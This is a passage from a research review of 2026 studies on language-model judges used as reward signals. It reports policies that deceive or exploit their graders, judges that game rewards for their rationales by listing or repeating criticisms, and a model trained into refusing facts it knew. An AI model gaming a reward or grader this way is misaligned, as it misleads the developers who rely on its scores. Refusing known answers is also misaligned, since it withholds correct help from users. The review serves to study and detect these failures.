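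$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} \le 1 - a$$

where $a$ is the judge's own accuracy on those problems. The judge solved 93% of them, so the bound is 7%. A judge that accepts 72% cannot be working independently, whatever its rationale claims about having recomputed the solution.

This remedy requires an answer that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays. The judge must also reach its answer independently of the response. Following the Arena-Hard instructions, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer before judging, but that answer was the policy's script under the policy's headings. The response had changed how GPT-4.1 interpreted the question. Zhou also tested a version in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the response, which would have prevented this.

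### When judges make the same mistakes

How much a second opinion is worth depends on how often the two judges are wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of responses with trusted labels. They convert a group of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, $\bar{\rho}$ is 0 and ten judges count as ten. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the correlation was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

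The strongest models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models. A small, dissimilar judge therefore adds more independent evidence than another top model. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their objections would be false alarms. Hossain and colleagues used existing responses that no policy had optimized to fool a judge, so judges' errors could overlap more on responses from a policy in training.

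Similarity to the reference judge may also explain why two experiments had different results on written reasoning. Reasoning judges did better in the Meta and Yale experiment, where the reference judge writes out its reasoning. Verdict-only judges usually did better in the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, where the reference judge gives only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and when they had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, the verdict-only side won just 42. They also found that in one setting, 94% of the outputs from the highly rated verdict-only policy began with the same line, which the ratings did not reflect.

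Judges can also share unjustified doubts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know", and 0 for a rejected answer. Before training, a Llama model knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with a strict judge, it refused to name 98% of them, though it still answered most correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The training set contained only twelve correct answers of this kind, and the judge rejected eleven. A majority vote of five equally strict judges still removed 85% to 95% of the answers about former states, because the judges had the same doubts. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know".

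These judges returned only a probability that the answer was correct, and written rationales might not have helped much. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set the acceptance threshold above 98% to make the judge strict. The judge could well have written that the answer was right, and the model would still have received a 0. An investigator would have needed to sort the rejected answers by topic to notice that eleven of them, out of 750 training questions, were about states that no longer exist.

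## Judges that misread or ignore a grading criterion

A judge can also misread a criterion when grading honest responses from a policy that hasn't learned to game the grading. Only someone who knows what the criterion's author meant can spot this, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that compare judges' scores and rationales with human grading. These studies use fixed sets of responses and show what a misreading looks like, but none used rationales to diagnose a training run.

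### Finding the error and giving the points anyway

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts scored every answer with a step-by-step marking scheme. Four language models, acting as judges, then scored the answers with the same scheme and explained their scores. For comparison, the experts and the judges also scored 224 answers to the same problems written by a range of smaller language models.

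| Judge | Same score as expert, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person rescored 50 of the student answers. The two human scores were identical for 82% of them and never differed by two points or more. The last column is the most relevant to a training log, which contains only model-written responses. The judges did better there, but even the best judge was off by at least two points on one answer in eight.

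In one case, the expert gave a student 2 points out of 14 and Gemini gave 11. The problem was to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at zero, its period and the intervals where it increases, and then prove an inequality. Early on, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so everything after that was about the wrong function.

In its explanation, Gemini called the slip a "Major Error", located it in the second line and gave the correct expression, so a missed slip does not explain the gap between the two scores. It then wrote that it had given full credit for the value at zero and the period, and partial credit for the later steps, under a rule it called "Error Carried Forward". Under this rule, which many school exams use, a student who makes a mistake and then reasons correctly from it loses points only for the mistake. The slip also had little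 effect on some of the answers, because 2 sin 2*x*, like sin 2*x*, is zero at *x* = 0 and repeats every π. Gemini also noted that the student's function happened to have the right minimum on the interval. The expert gave no points for the second part.

So anyone repairing this judge can focus on how it awards points rather than on its algebra. The judge's prompt is unclear about scoring. It defines a label such as "3 points" in the reference answer to mean that all steps up to the label are correct, which fits the expert's approach. But it also asks for partial credit and has no rule for work that follows an error.

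In another solution that Gemini graded, a student found the value that makes a sequence geometric by checking the first three terms, but never proved that the pattern continues and later left a term out of a sum. In its explanation, Gemini named both faults but deducted only one point for the missing proof. It gave the solution 10 out of 14, and the expert gave 5.

Mao and colleagues sorted by cause the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more. A language model proposed a category after reading the answer, both scores and Gemini's explanation, and experts corrected the result. The disagreement was about how severely to penalize an error in 26 cases, gaps in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or presentation in 18. In one of those 18, Gemini gave full marks because the words "By the Law of Cosines" implied that the student had done the algebra, much as other judges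 filled in missing answers for a policy. Mao and colleagues print only four of the 64 answers and don't count how many of Gemini's explanations named the key error.

In the trigonometry case, Gemini may have cited the rule to justify a score it had already given, because the prompt asks for the score before the explanation. One could test this by telling the judge not to give credit after an error and having it regrade the answer. Mao and colleagues tried three other prompting methods, which raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to between 31% and 35%. Adding two graded examples to the prompt lowered it to 26.0%. They conclude that prompts alone cannot easily close the gap. But the fix that the rationale suggests remains untested, since neither of the two reworded prompts they print has a rule against credit after an error, and both draw the judge's attention to whether the student's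 later steps follow from the earlier ones.

### When the explanation and the verdict disagree

Some misgraded responses are easier to find because the judge's explanation supports a different verdict from the one it gave. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in judgments saved from training runs. They trained small policies on medical and science questions, with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. gpt-oss-120b then audited a fixed set of the saved judgments, and for each one it was given the response, criterion, explanation and verdict. No human checked its decisions.

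A verdict of "true" is consistent with the judge's explanation only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion. A verdict of "false" is consistent if the explanation identifies at least one part that the response misses, contradicts or covers insufficiently. A score from 0 to 10 must reasonably reflect how fully the response meets the criterion according to the explanation, with some leeway between the extremes. An explanation too vague to justify the verdict or score fails.

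These rules would catch a common mix-up with criteria that describe a fault. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is short, the right verdict is "false". A judge that writes "The response is concise" but answers "true" has probably taken "true" to mean "good". The prompt used in training includes a worked example to prevent this. However, Gemini's score of 11 out of 14 would probably pass the audit, because Gemini's explanation describes a mostly sound solution with one major error, and the auditor's instructions forbid failing a score merely because the auditor would have graded differently.

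Zhang and colleagues compare judge designs across eight combinations of two policies, two judges and two subjects, and then compare the trained policies' scores on four test sets. They do not give a single rate of disagreement.

| Change to the judge | Consistency of explanation and verdict | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
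| Verdict before the explanation instead of after it | Higher in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | Much lower with the small judge, mixed with the larger one | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |

The consistency of a judge's explanations therefore did not reliably predict which judge would train the better policy. Judges that scored responses from 0 to 10 gave less consistent explanations but usually trained better policies. This is probably because the scores separate responses that would otherwise all be marked "true", and GRPO learns nothing when every response gets the same reward. Many of the differences between policies were also small, such as 0.158 against 0.164 on a medical test.

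The explanations in the second row were written after the verdicts, so they cannot have influenced them, yet they agreed with the verdicts more often. A judge that already has its verdict can write a good justification for it, so consistency between a logged explanation and its verdict is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

### "Not explicitly stated"

When a judge repeatedly misreads a criterion, the same phrase may appear in many of its rationales. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found such a misreading in a study of interviews with math teachers. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them on ready-made criteria from Amazon's evaluation service and explained each score. For a sample of 60, trained raters also scored the interpretations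 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each.

One criterion was faithfulness, which Amazon defines as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information. In one excerpt, an interviewer says "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it a 2 on the same scale because the interpretation "introduces information not explicitly stated". In another excerpt, a model inferred that an unreliable system had frustrated the speaker. The raters gave that 4.22, and the judge again gave a 2, for adding interpretation beyond the original content.

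The judge interpreted faithfulness as closeness to the speaker's words. But the researchers had told the models to convey what the speaker meant rather than repeat the exact wording, so the judge was penalizing the models for following their instructions. Amazon's definition partly contributed to this error. It suits factual summaries, where unsupported additions are usually mistakes, but it leaves unclear whether a well-supported inference counts as "unsupported information".

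The opposite error is harder to spot. When a speaker said "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model wrote that the speaker "describes extensive experience as an educator". The raters gave this 2.22. The judge gave it a 5 and called it "Faithful to the speaker's statement", a phrase that would fit any correct pass. Han and colleagues think the judge rewarded a match in topic. The printed words don't mention extensive experience, so a strictly literal judge should have objected. This judge therefore didn't apply its own narrow reading consistently either.

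Han and colleagues found these cases by reading the explanations where human and machine scores differed most. They don't report how often the phrase appears, or how often it accompanies a score that people would accept. The human scores in these comparisons also average the raters' three criteria, so part of each gap may arise because the raters and the judge were scoring different things.

### Whether the rationale names the real fault

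Researchers can more easily measure how often rationales identify the actual fault in a response when they have planted the fault themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers in which a language model had planted one known error, such as a made-up fact or a missing exception. Seven judges picked the better answer in each pair and gave a short rationale. When a judge picked correctly, another model checked whether the rationale pointed out the planted error. General praise for the better answer didn't count, nor did naming a different error.

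On 245 hard pairs, GPT-4o-mini's rationales passed this check 75.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 85.7%. These rates are close only because they leave out wrong verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini was right about far fewer pairs. Counting all pairs, it gave a correct verdict with a supporting rationale 20.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 75.0% is also based on very few rationales, with a confidence interval of 25% to 100%. A person who reviewed 120 of the checks agreed with 110 and thought the checking model had been too strict in the other ten. The reviewer could see the model's decisions, which probably raised the agreement.

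The measure is designed to find correct verdicts with wrong reasons. It excludes the rationales of wrong verdicts, which are needed to find misread criteria. Applying the same check to those rationales would also be useful, because it could separate judges that miss an error from judges that find it and excuse it. Gemini's explanation in the trigonometry case would pass the check, since it identifies the student's error exactly.

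### Reading a log one criterion at a time

Developers could search a training log for misreadings in much the same way, although none of these studies did so. Suppose a policy is learning to interpret interview excerpts, and a judge grades each response on three criteria in separate calls. The developers could group all judgments from a stretch of training by criterion, then collect the judge's reasons for failing responses by searching for repeated phrases or having a model sort the explanations.

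Next, the person who wrote each criterion grades 50 of the failed responses and 50 of the passed ones, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. If many of the verdicts are wrong, that person rewords the criterion, and the judge regrades the same 100 responses. Any large shift in the verdicts should then come from the new wording. The counts in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Failures in the log | Most common reason given | Wrong failures out of 50, before and after rewording | Wrong passes out of 50, before and after rewording |
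|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is faithful to the speaker | 900 | Adds something "not explicitly stated" (640) | 32, then 6 | 5, then 7 |
| Has at most 40 words | 240 | Lacks detail (150) | 31, then 29 | 18, then 17 |
| Gives the speaker no advice | 120 | Recommends something (112) | 2, not reworded | 1, not reworded |

The author disagrees with 32 of the 50 sampled failures on faithfulness, which suggests that nearly 600 of the 900 failures are wrong. To address the most common reason for disagreement, the criterion might be reworded as "Conveys what the speaker meant; accept inferences about feelings or causes that the context supports." Wrong failures then drop to 6, and wrong passes barely rise. The second result matters because a wording that made the judge pass everything would also eliminate wrong failures.

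Rewording the word-limit criterion hardly helps. Even when the new wording requires a word count, the judge's main criticism is still "lacks detail," which has nothing to do with length. The developers should check the word limit with a program instead of the judge.

The developers could have found both problems without rationales, as long as the log kept a separate verdict for each criterion. The author would still have disagreed with 32 of the 50 failures on faithfulness. But the developers would have had to work out from the responses what the 32 had in common, and they could not have searched the other 850 failures for a phrase. If the log had held only the total reward, they wouldn't have known which criterion to look at.

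Some verdicts change on regrading even when the criterion's wording stays the same. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge graded ten fixed solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on rubric items agreed 98.3% of the time. At that rate, about one verdict in 50 would differ between two gradings. Other judges may be much less stable, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found weaker models highly sensitive to variations in the prompt. It is therefore worth regrading the sample twice more, once with the old wording and once with a paraphrase of it. If the paraphrase changes as many verdicts as the new criterion does, the new criterion has not fixed a misreading. The criterion's author should also test the final wording on responses that were not used to write it.

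### A vague criterion or an ignored one

Rewording a clear criterion won't help if the judge is ignoring it, so this is worth testing separately. One test is to reverse the criterion while keeping the response the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. A language model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded the same response against both versions. The judge's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another.

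These figures suggest that the judge often gave the criterion little attention, but they probably overstate the problem. A response that never mentions a hospital fails both "tells the user to go to the hospital" and "tells the user to stay at home", so a judge that reads both carefully will fail it both times. The test is much more reliable when exactly one of the two criteria must be true of any response, as with "has at most 40 words" and "has more than 40 words". A judge that gives both the same verdict on the same response has made a mistake on one of them.

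Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but errors in reversing the criterion cannot explain this result.

To check whether a criterion is vague, developers can use two instructions that Zhang and colleagues used to test how stable their judges were. The strict one tells the judge to count a requirement as met only if it can observe this directly in the response. The lenient one also accepts requirements that the response as a whole reasonably supports. If many verdicts on a criterion change between the two, the criterion probably doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and its author should decide. The faithfulness criterion would probably show this pattern.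 If the judge ignores a criterion, neither switching instructions nor a reversal should change the verdicts much.

Disagreement between judges can also suggest that a criterion is unclear, and checking for it takes less work because the criterion doesn't have to be reworded. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared four judges with a reference judge, using a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. Agreement was 0.72 for one type of criterion and 0.61 for another, although the second figure comes from only 59 judgments. Judges can also share a misreading, so high agreement doesn't show that a criterion is clear.

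Close agreement between graders doesn't prove that a criterion is clear either. The two graders in the exam study almost never differed by much, which suggests that the marking scheme was clear to them, but they may have shared a convention about work that follows an error, which the judge's prompt didn't include. Before deciding that a judge ignores a clear criterion, developers should give the judge's exact prompt to someone outside the team and check whether that person grades the way the author does.

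## Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons in two training runs

Comparing a judge's verdicts with a person's shows which responses the judge misgraded, but not when it picked the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response comforts the user and gives advice in a bulleted list. The other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends exposure therapy. A judge correctly prefers the first, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. The reason given in the reference explanation is that the response is kind.

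The bad reason still leads to the correct verdict on this pair, because the kinder response also has the bullet points. But if the bullet points caused the verdict, a policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write bullet points whether or not it also learns to be kind.

### Two judges with almost the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared two judges. RRM-32B is a specialized judge with 32 billion parameters, which its developers trained by rewarding correct verdicts. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model less than half that size. On three public sets of response pairs with known preferences, the judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

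The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 if not. To limit gains from padding, the policy also received −1 if its response was more than 60% longer than the other model's for short texts, or more than 40% longer for long ones.

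The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues also tested the policies periodically on benchmarks for math, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B as the judge, performance deteriorated, which they call a collapse. The correlations they report imply that this policy ended at about 54.8, so it probably improved at first and then lost most of the gain. The decline was much milder than in the runs that ended in placeholders, but the reward curve didn't show it here either.

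### Counting verdicts with the right reasons

To find out how the judges differed, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' rationales on the three sets of response pairs. They needed a reference explanation for each pair. One of the sets, HelpSteer3, includes comments from human annotators, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into a single explanation for each pair. The other two sets record only which response is better, so Gemini wrote a justification for that preference.

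Gemini then picked out the factors that had decided the reference judgment, such as a factual error, and looked for them in each judge's rationale. A rationale failed if it missed these factors, invented reasons or was vague, for example by saying only that one response was "more detailed".

Suppose there are $N$ pairs, the judge gets $C$ of them right, and $G$ of those correct verdicts have a rationale that passes. Then

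$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{spurious correctness} = \frac{C-G}{C}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{G}{N}$$

Spurious correctness is a share of the correct verdicts only, while fidelity is a share of all pairs. Fidelity therefore equals accuracy multiplied by one minus the spurious share. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, that is 0.747 × (1 − 0.590), or 30.6%. The same results per 1,000 pairs are:

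| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 747 | 741 |
| Correct, but the rationale fails | 441 (59.0% of correct verdicts) | 296 (40.0%) |
| Correct, and the rationale passes | 306 (fidelity 30.6%) | 445 (fidelity 44.5%) |

RRM-32B had six more correct verdicts but 139 fewer with an acceptable reason. The gap was similar on the other two sets, where its fidelity was 56.0% compared with 70.2% on one and 24.5% compared with 41.1% on the other.

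Two scalar reward models with the same accuracy couldn't be compared this way, because they give only scores. But these rationales came from benchmark pairs. Lai and colleagues don't report reading any rationales that RRM-32B wrote during the training run, or describe what its policy learned to do. Their result suggests that a developer with reference explanations could have seen a warning before training began, but it doesn't show that someone reading the log would have noticed the decline or found its cause.

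### How far two runs support a causal claim

Lai and colleagues think that the policy exploited the superficial features behind RRM-32B's verdicts. This is plausible, but two runs aren't enough to establish it. The judges differ in size and training as well as in their rationales, and another run with the same judge might have gone differently. A rationale can also fail the check because it is vague, even if the judge was responding to the right features. Since the policy never sees the rationale, bad reasons can harm it only if they reflect what determined the verdict, and whether they do requires a separate test.

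The researchers also have results for five more judges, most of which they trained themselves. Across all seven judges, fidelity on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average score of the resulting policy, while accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B, the judge that suggested the hypothesis in the first place. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published scores gives a different picture:

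| Pairs used to test the judges | Accuracy, all seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on every set, but accuracy no longer looks useless. The six remaining judges also provide less evidence than six unrelated judges would, because they are three versions each of two Qwen3 models.

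A further weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, decided which rationales matched them, and was itself one of the judges under test. It had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three sets, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%, and the highest fidelity on two. A bias toward its own way of explaining things would produce the same pattern. This matters less for the comparison of RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, since neither is a Gemini model, although one judge's style might still be closer to Gemini's.

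Lai and colleagues had people repeat the matching for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). But the people compared the rationales with the same references that Gemini had prepared, so the check tested whether Gemini could match two explanations. A flawed reference would have misled both Gemini and the people.

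### Matching human reasons one by one

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba relied more directly on human reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into single, specific criticisms, dropping vague remarks. This produced 1,000 pairs with an average of 4.4 criticisms each. The team checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

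A judge under test has to give five reasons along with its verdict. Another model, the evaluator, then matches these to the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a judge gets little credit for a broad complaint that touches on several. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

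where $H_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the total score of the best one-to-one matching.

In one pair, a user asks for ads for "Tips" that tell people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred response B. They noted that response A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. The reasons o3-mini gave matched none of the annotators' four points. Among other things, it praised B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" and faulted A for not mentioning a character count. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four, since it noticed that some of A's ads were too long, that A omitted the product's name and that B omitted "in advance".

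A policy trained with a judge like o3-mini might learn that announcing a limit earns as much reward as keeping to it. This resembles the judgment in the Meta and Yale experiment where the judge repeated a response's description of itself. The human points are also open to dispute. A's first ad has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without, so whether it breaks the limit depends on whether hashtags count.

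Over the whole set, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on consistency. This score can understate how many of a model's reasons were valid, because a valid criticism that the annotators didn't make adds nothing to it. The human points also combine comments from several annotators, and the team doesn't report how many of those points one careful person would find.

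Results depend heavily on how the reasons are tested. Gemini 3 Pro scores almost perfectly on HelpSteer3 in Lai and colleagues' test, but it recovers less than 40% of the points humans made in the Qwen study. This is partly because the first test asks only for the deciding factors, and probably also because Gemini prepared the references for it. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 differ in a similar way. Lai and colleagues found spurious reasons behind 12.4% of them, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which compared the model's critiques with human ones, found flawed critiques behind 26.1%. A rate of spurious correctness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the reference and how strict the matching was.

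The Qwen team's scores depend little on the model that does the matching. When the team replaced one evaluator, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, the tested models' average scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983). Rankings were also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. These results are good evidence that the measure ranks judges reliably. They are weaker evidence about any single rationale, because errors on individual pairs can cancel out in an average.

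### Training judges on their reasons

Both teams also trained two copies of the same model as judges, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other for correct verdicts with good reasons. This comparison is cleaner than the one between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues gave the second copy a reward of 1 only if its verdict was correct and its rationale matched the reference. They used gpt-oss-120b to check the match because calling Gemini throughout training would have cost too much.

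The results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, with the average benchmark score of the policy that each judge then trained, were:

| Training of the judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Verdicts and rationales | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made this judge more accurate but its reasons worse. The policy it trained was no worse as a result, which doesn't fit well with the idea that spurious reasons make policies worse. Training the judge on rationales helped at both model sizes. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy averages were 58.1 without judge training, 57.6 with verdicts only and 59.7 with rationales.

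Nearly 90% of the improvement over the untrained 14B judge came from two of the eight benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard-V2, which language models grade. The Meta and Yale policy earned high Arena-Hard scores by deceiving the grader, so these gains need some independent support. The comparison with the verdict-only judge provides it, because there the policy also scored 1.0 to 3.2 points higher on two math competitions and a science test, which all have fixed answers.

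The improvement may have come from more accurate verdicts rather than better reasons. The judge trained on rationales was nearly four points more accurate on RewardBench 2. It had learned from explanations that Gemini wrote or edited, which contain far more information than labels do. A policy benefits from more accurate verdicts regardless of the quality of the rationales. Separating the two effects would require judges that give different reasons but agree on nearly every verdict, including those on responses from late in training.

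The Qwen team multiplied a score for the judge's reasons by 1 if its verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The score for reasons was higher when the judge listed the important ones first. Rationale consistency was 25% before training, 21% after training on verdicts only and 37% after training on both verdicts and reasons. DeepSeek-R1 produced these figures, and a different model had graded the reasons during training, so the improvement was not limited to the training grader's scores. On creative writing, the three figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so training on reasons as well prevented a decline but raised consistency little above its starting level.

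The judge trained only on verdicts and the judge given rationale training were about equally accurate during training, so their accuracy did not reveal that their reasons were diverging. Before training, 94% of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence from the responses. After training on verdicts only, 45% did, and the rest named a general standard or offered generic praise. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training, but fell to almost zero with rationale training. Careful checking takes effort, and a reward for the verdict alone gives the judge little incentive to do it.

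One example in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares two lists of moves for a video game character. The annotators criticized the losing response for writing "streets of anger" instead of "streets of rage", formatting its lists inconsistently and omitting a section. The judge named one of these three faults before training, none after training on verdicts only, and all three after training on rationales. The verdict-only judge correctly pointed out that the response had misspelled the character's name, but this earned no credit because the annotators hadn't listed it.

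The Qwen team found a much smaller policy gain on Arena-Hard's harder prompts than on creative writing. The policy from the rationale-trained judge scored 21.2% and the other policy scored 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared two policies directly, and the one trained with a rationale-supervised judge won 52% of the time and lost 39%. All four graders favored it, but they were all language models, and their margins ranged from about 5 to 23 points.

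### How judges exploit a reward for rationales

A judge that is rewarded for its reasons can learn to exploit that reward, just as a policy can exploit a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports two cases of this. In its experiments, a judge received a bonus when its critique resembled a human one. At first the bonus was based on recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to produce a very large number of criticisms, because a long enough list will include most of what a person might say. Its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

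The obvious fix is to count precision as well, meaning the share of the judge's own points that match a human one. The researchers combined the two in the usual way:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. In longer runs, the judge began repeating identical criticisms. Its outputs became extremely long and the reward for its critiques rose, but its verdicts got worse.

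The paper doesn't explain why repetition raised the reward, but arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose a person made two points, and the judge makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and $F_1$ is 0.33, which is below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the judge states the matching point five times and the grader counts every copy, precision rises to 5/8 and $F_1$ to 0.56, so the judge gets the bonus without making a new point. The researchers responded by telling the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

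Even without padding, rewarding a judge for its rationales can lead it to write rationales that contradict its verdicts. The Qwen team tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the rationale and 0.2 on the verdict. Under this formula, a judge with a rationale score of 0.5 and the wrong verdict receives 0.40, while a judge with a rationale score of 0.1 and the right verdict receives 0.28. Multiplication gives them 0 and 0.1. The judge trained on the sum scored slightly higher on benchmarks, averaging 85.5% against 84.6%, but 16.5% of its rationales contradicted its verdict, compared with 0.9% under multiplication. If a log contained rationales from the judge trained on the sum, about one in six would contradict the reward that the policy received.

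### Reading rationales from a trained judge

How a judge was trained therefore affects how to read its rationales. A judge trained only on verdicts tends to drift toward phrases like "more comprehensive", which could accompany almost any verdict and give an investigator little to search for. But because training didn't reward this wording, if such phrases become more common while accuracy stays the same, that is a fairly reliable sign that the judge has stopped checking details.

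Rationale training makes a judge's critiques much more useful to search. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the judge trained this way used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often. Readers would probably find these critiques more convincing. However, the training rewarded the judge for sounding like human critics, so its resemblance to them is weaker evidence of sound judgment than it would otherwise be.

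A program can catch the crudest problems by counting repeated criticisms and tracking the length of rationales. Checking whether a criticism is right is much harder to automate. The same researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand and asked models whether each one was correct. Without a human critique for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%, so the two smaller models did no better than chance. When the models compared the main points with a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%.

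Training logs normally contain no human critiques, so an automated reader has to check the judge's reasons without them, which is a weaker check. A small model trained to predict the missing scores became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, unless the researchers kept retraining it on new critiques with human references. Developers who want the stronger check need people to write their own reasons for a sample of rollouts, including some from late in training, and should keep those reasons out of the judge's training data.

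## Testing whether a judge's reasons are the ones that moved its score

A judge's verdict may depend on something other than the reasons it gives, even when people agree with all of them. Suppose a user asks how far away the Moon is. One answer swaps two digits and says, in a single sentence, that the distance is 348,000 kilometers. The other gives the correct average, about 384,000 kilometers, then rephrases it for four more sentences. The judge prefers the longer answer and writes that it is more accurate.

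This rationale is plausible because the longer answer is more accurate, and accuracy is a good reason to prefer it. But the rationale is faithful only if accuracy affected the verdict. If the judge would have picked the longer answer whichever number it contained, the policy is being rewarded for length even though the logged rationale cites accuracy. Testing this requires changing the input, as with the link in the rice example.

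### Changing the labels and keeping the text

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the label stating where a text came from, which should not affect how the text is judged. They built a set of 1,000 summaries and had five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare them in pairs. A label could attribute a summary to a language model or to an older program that copies sentences from the document.

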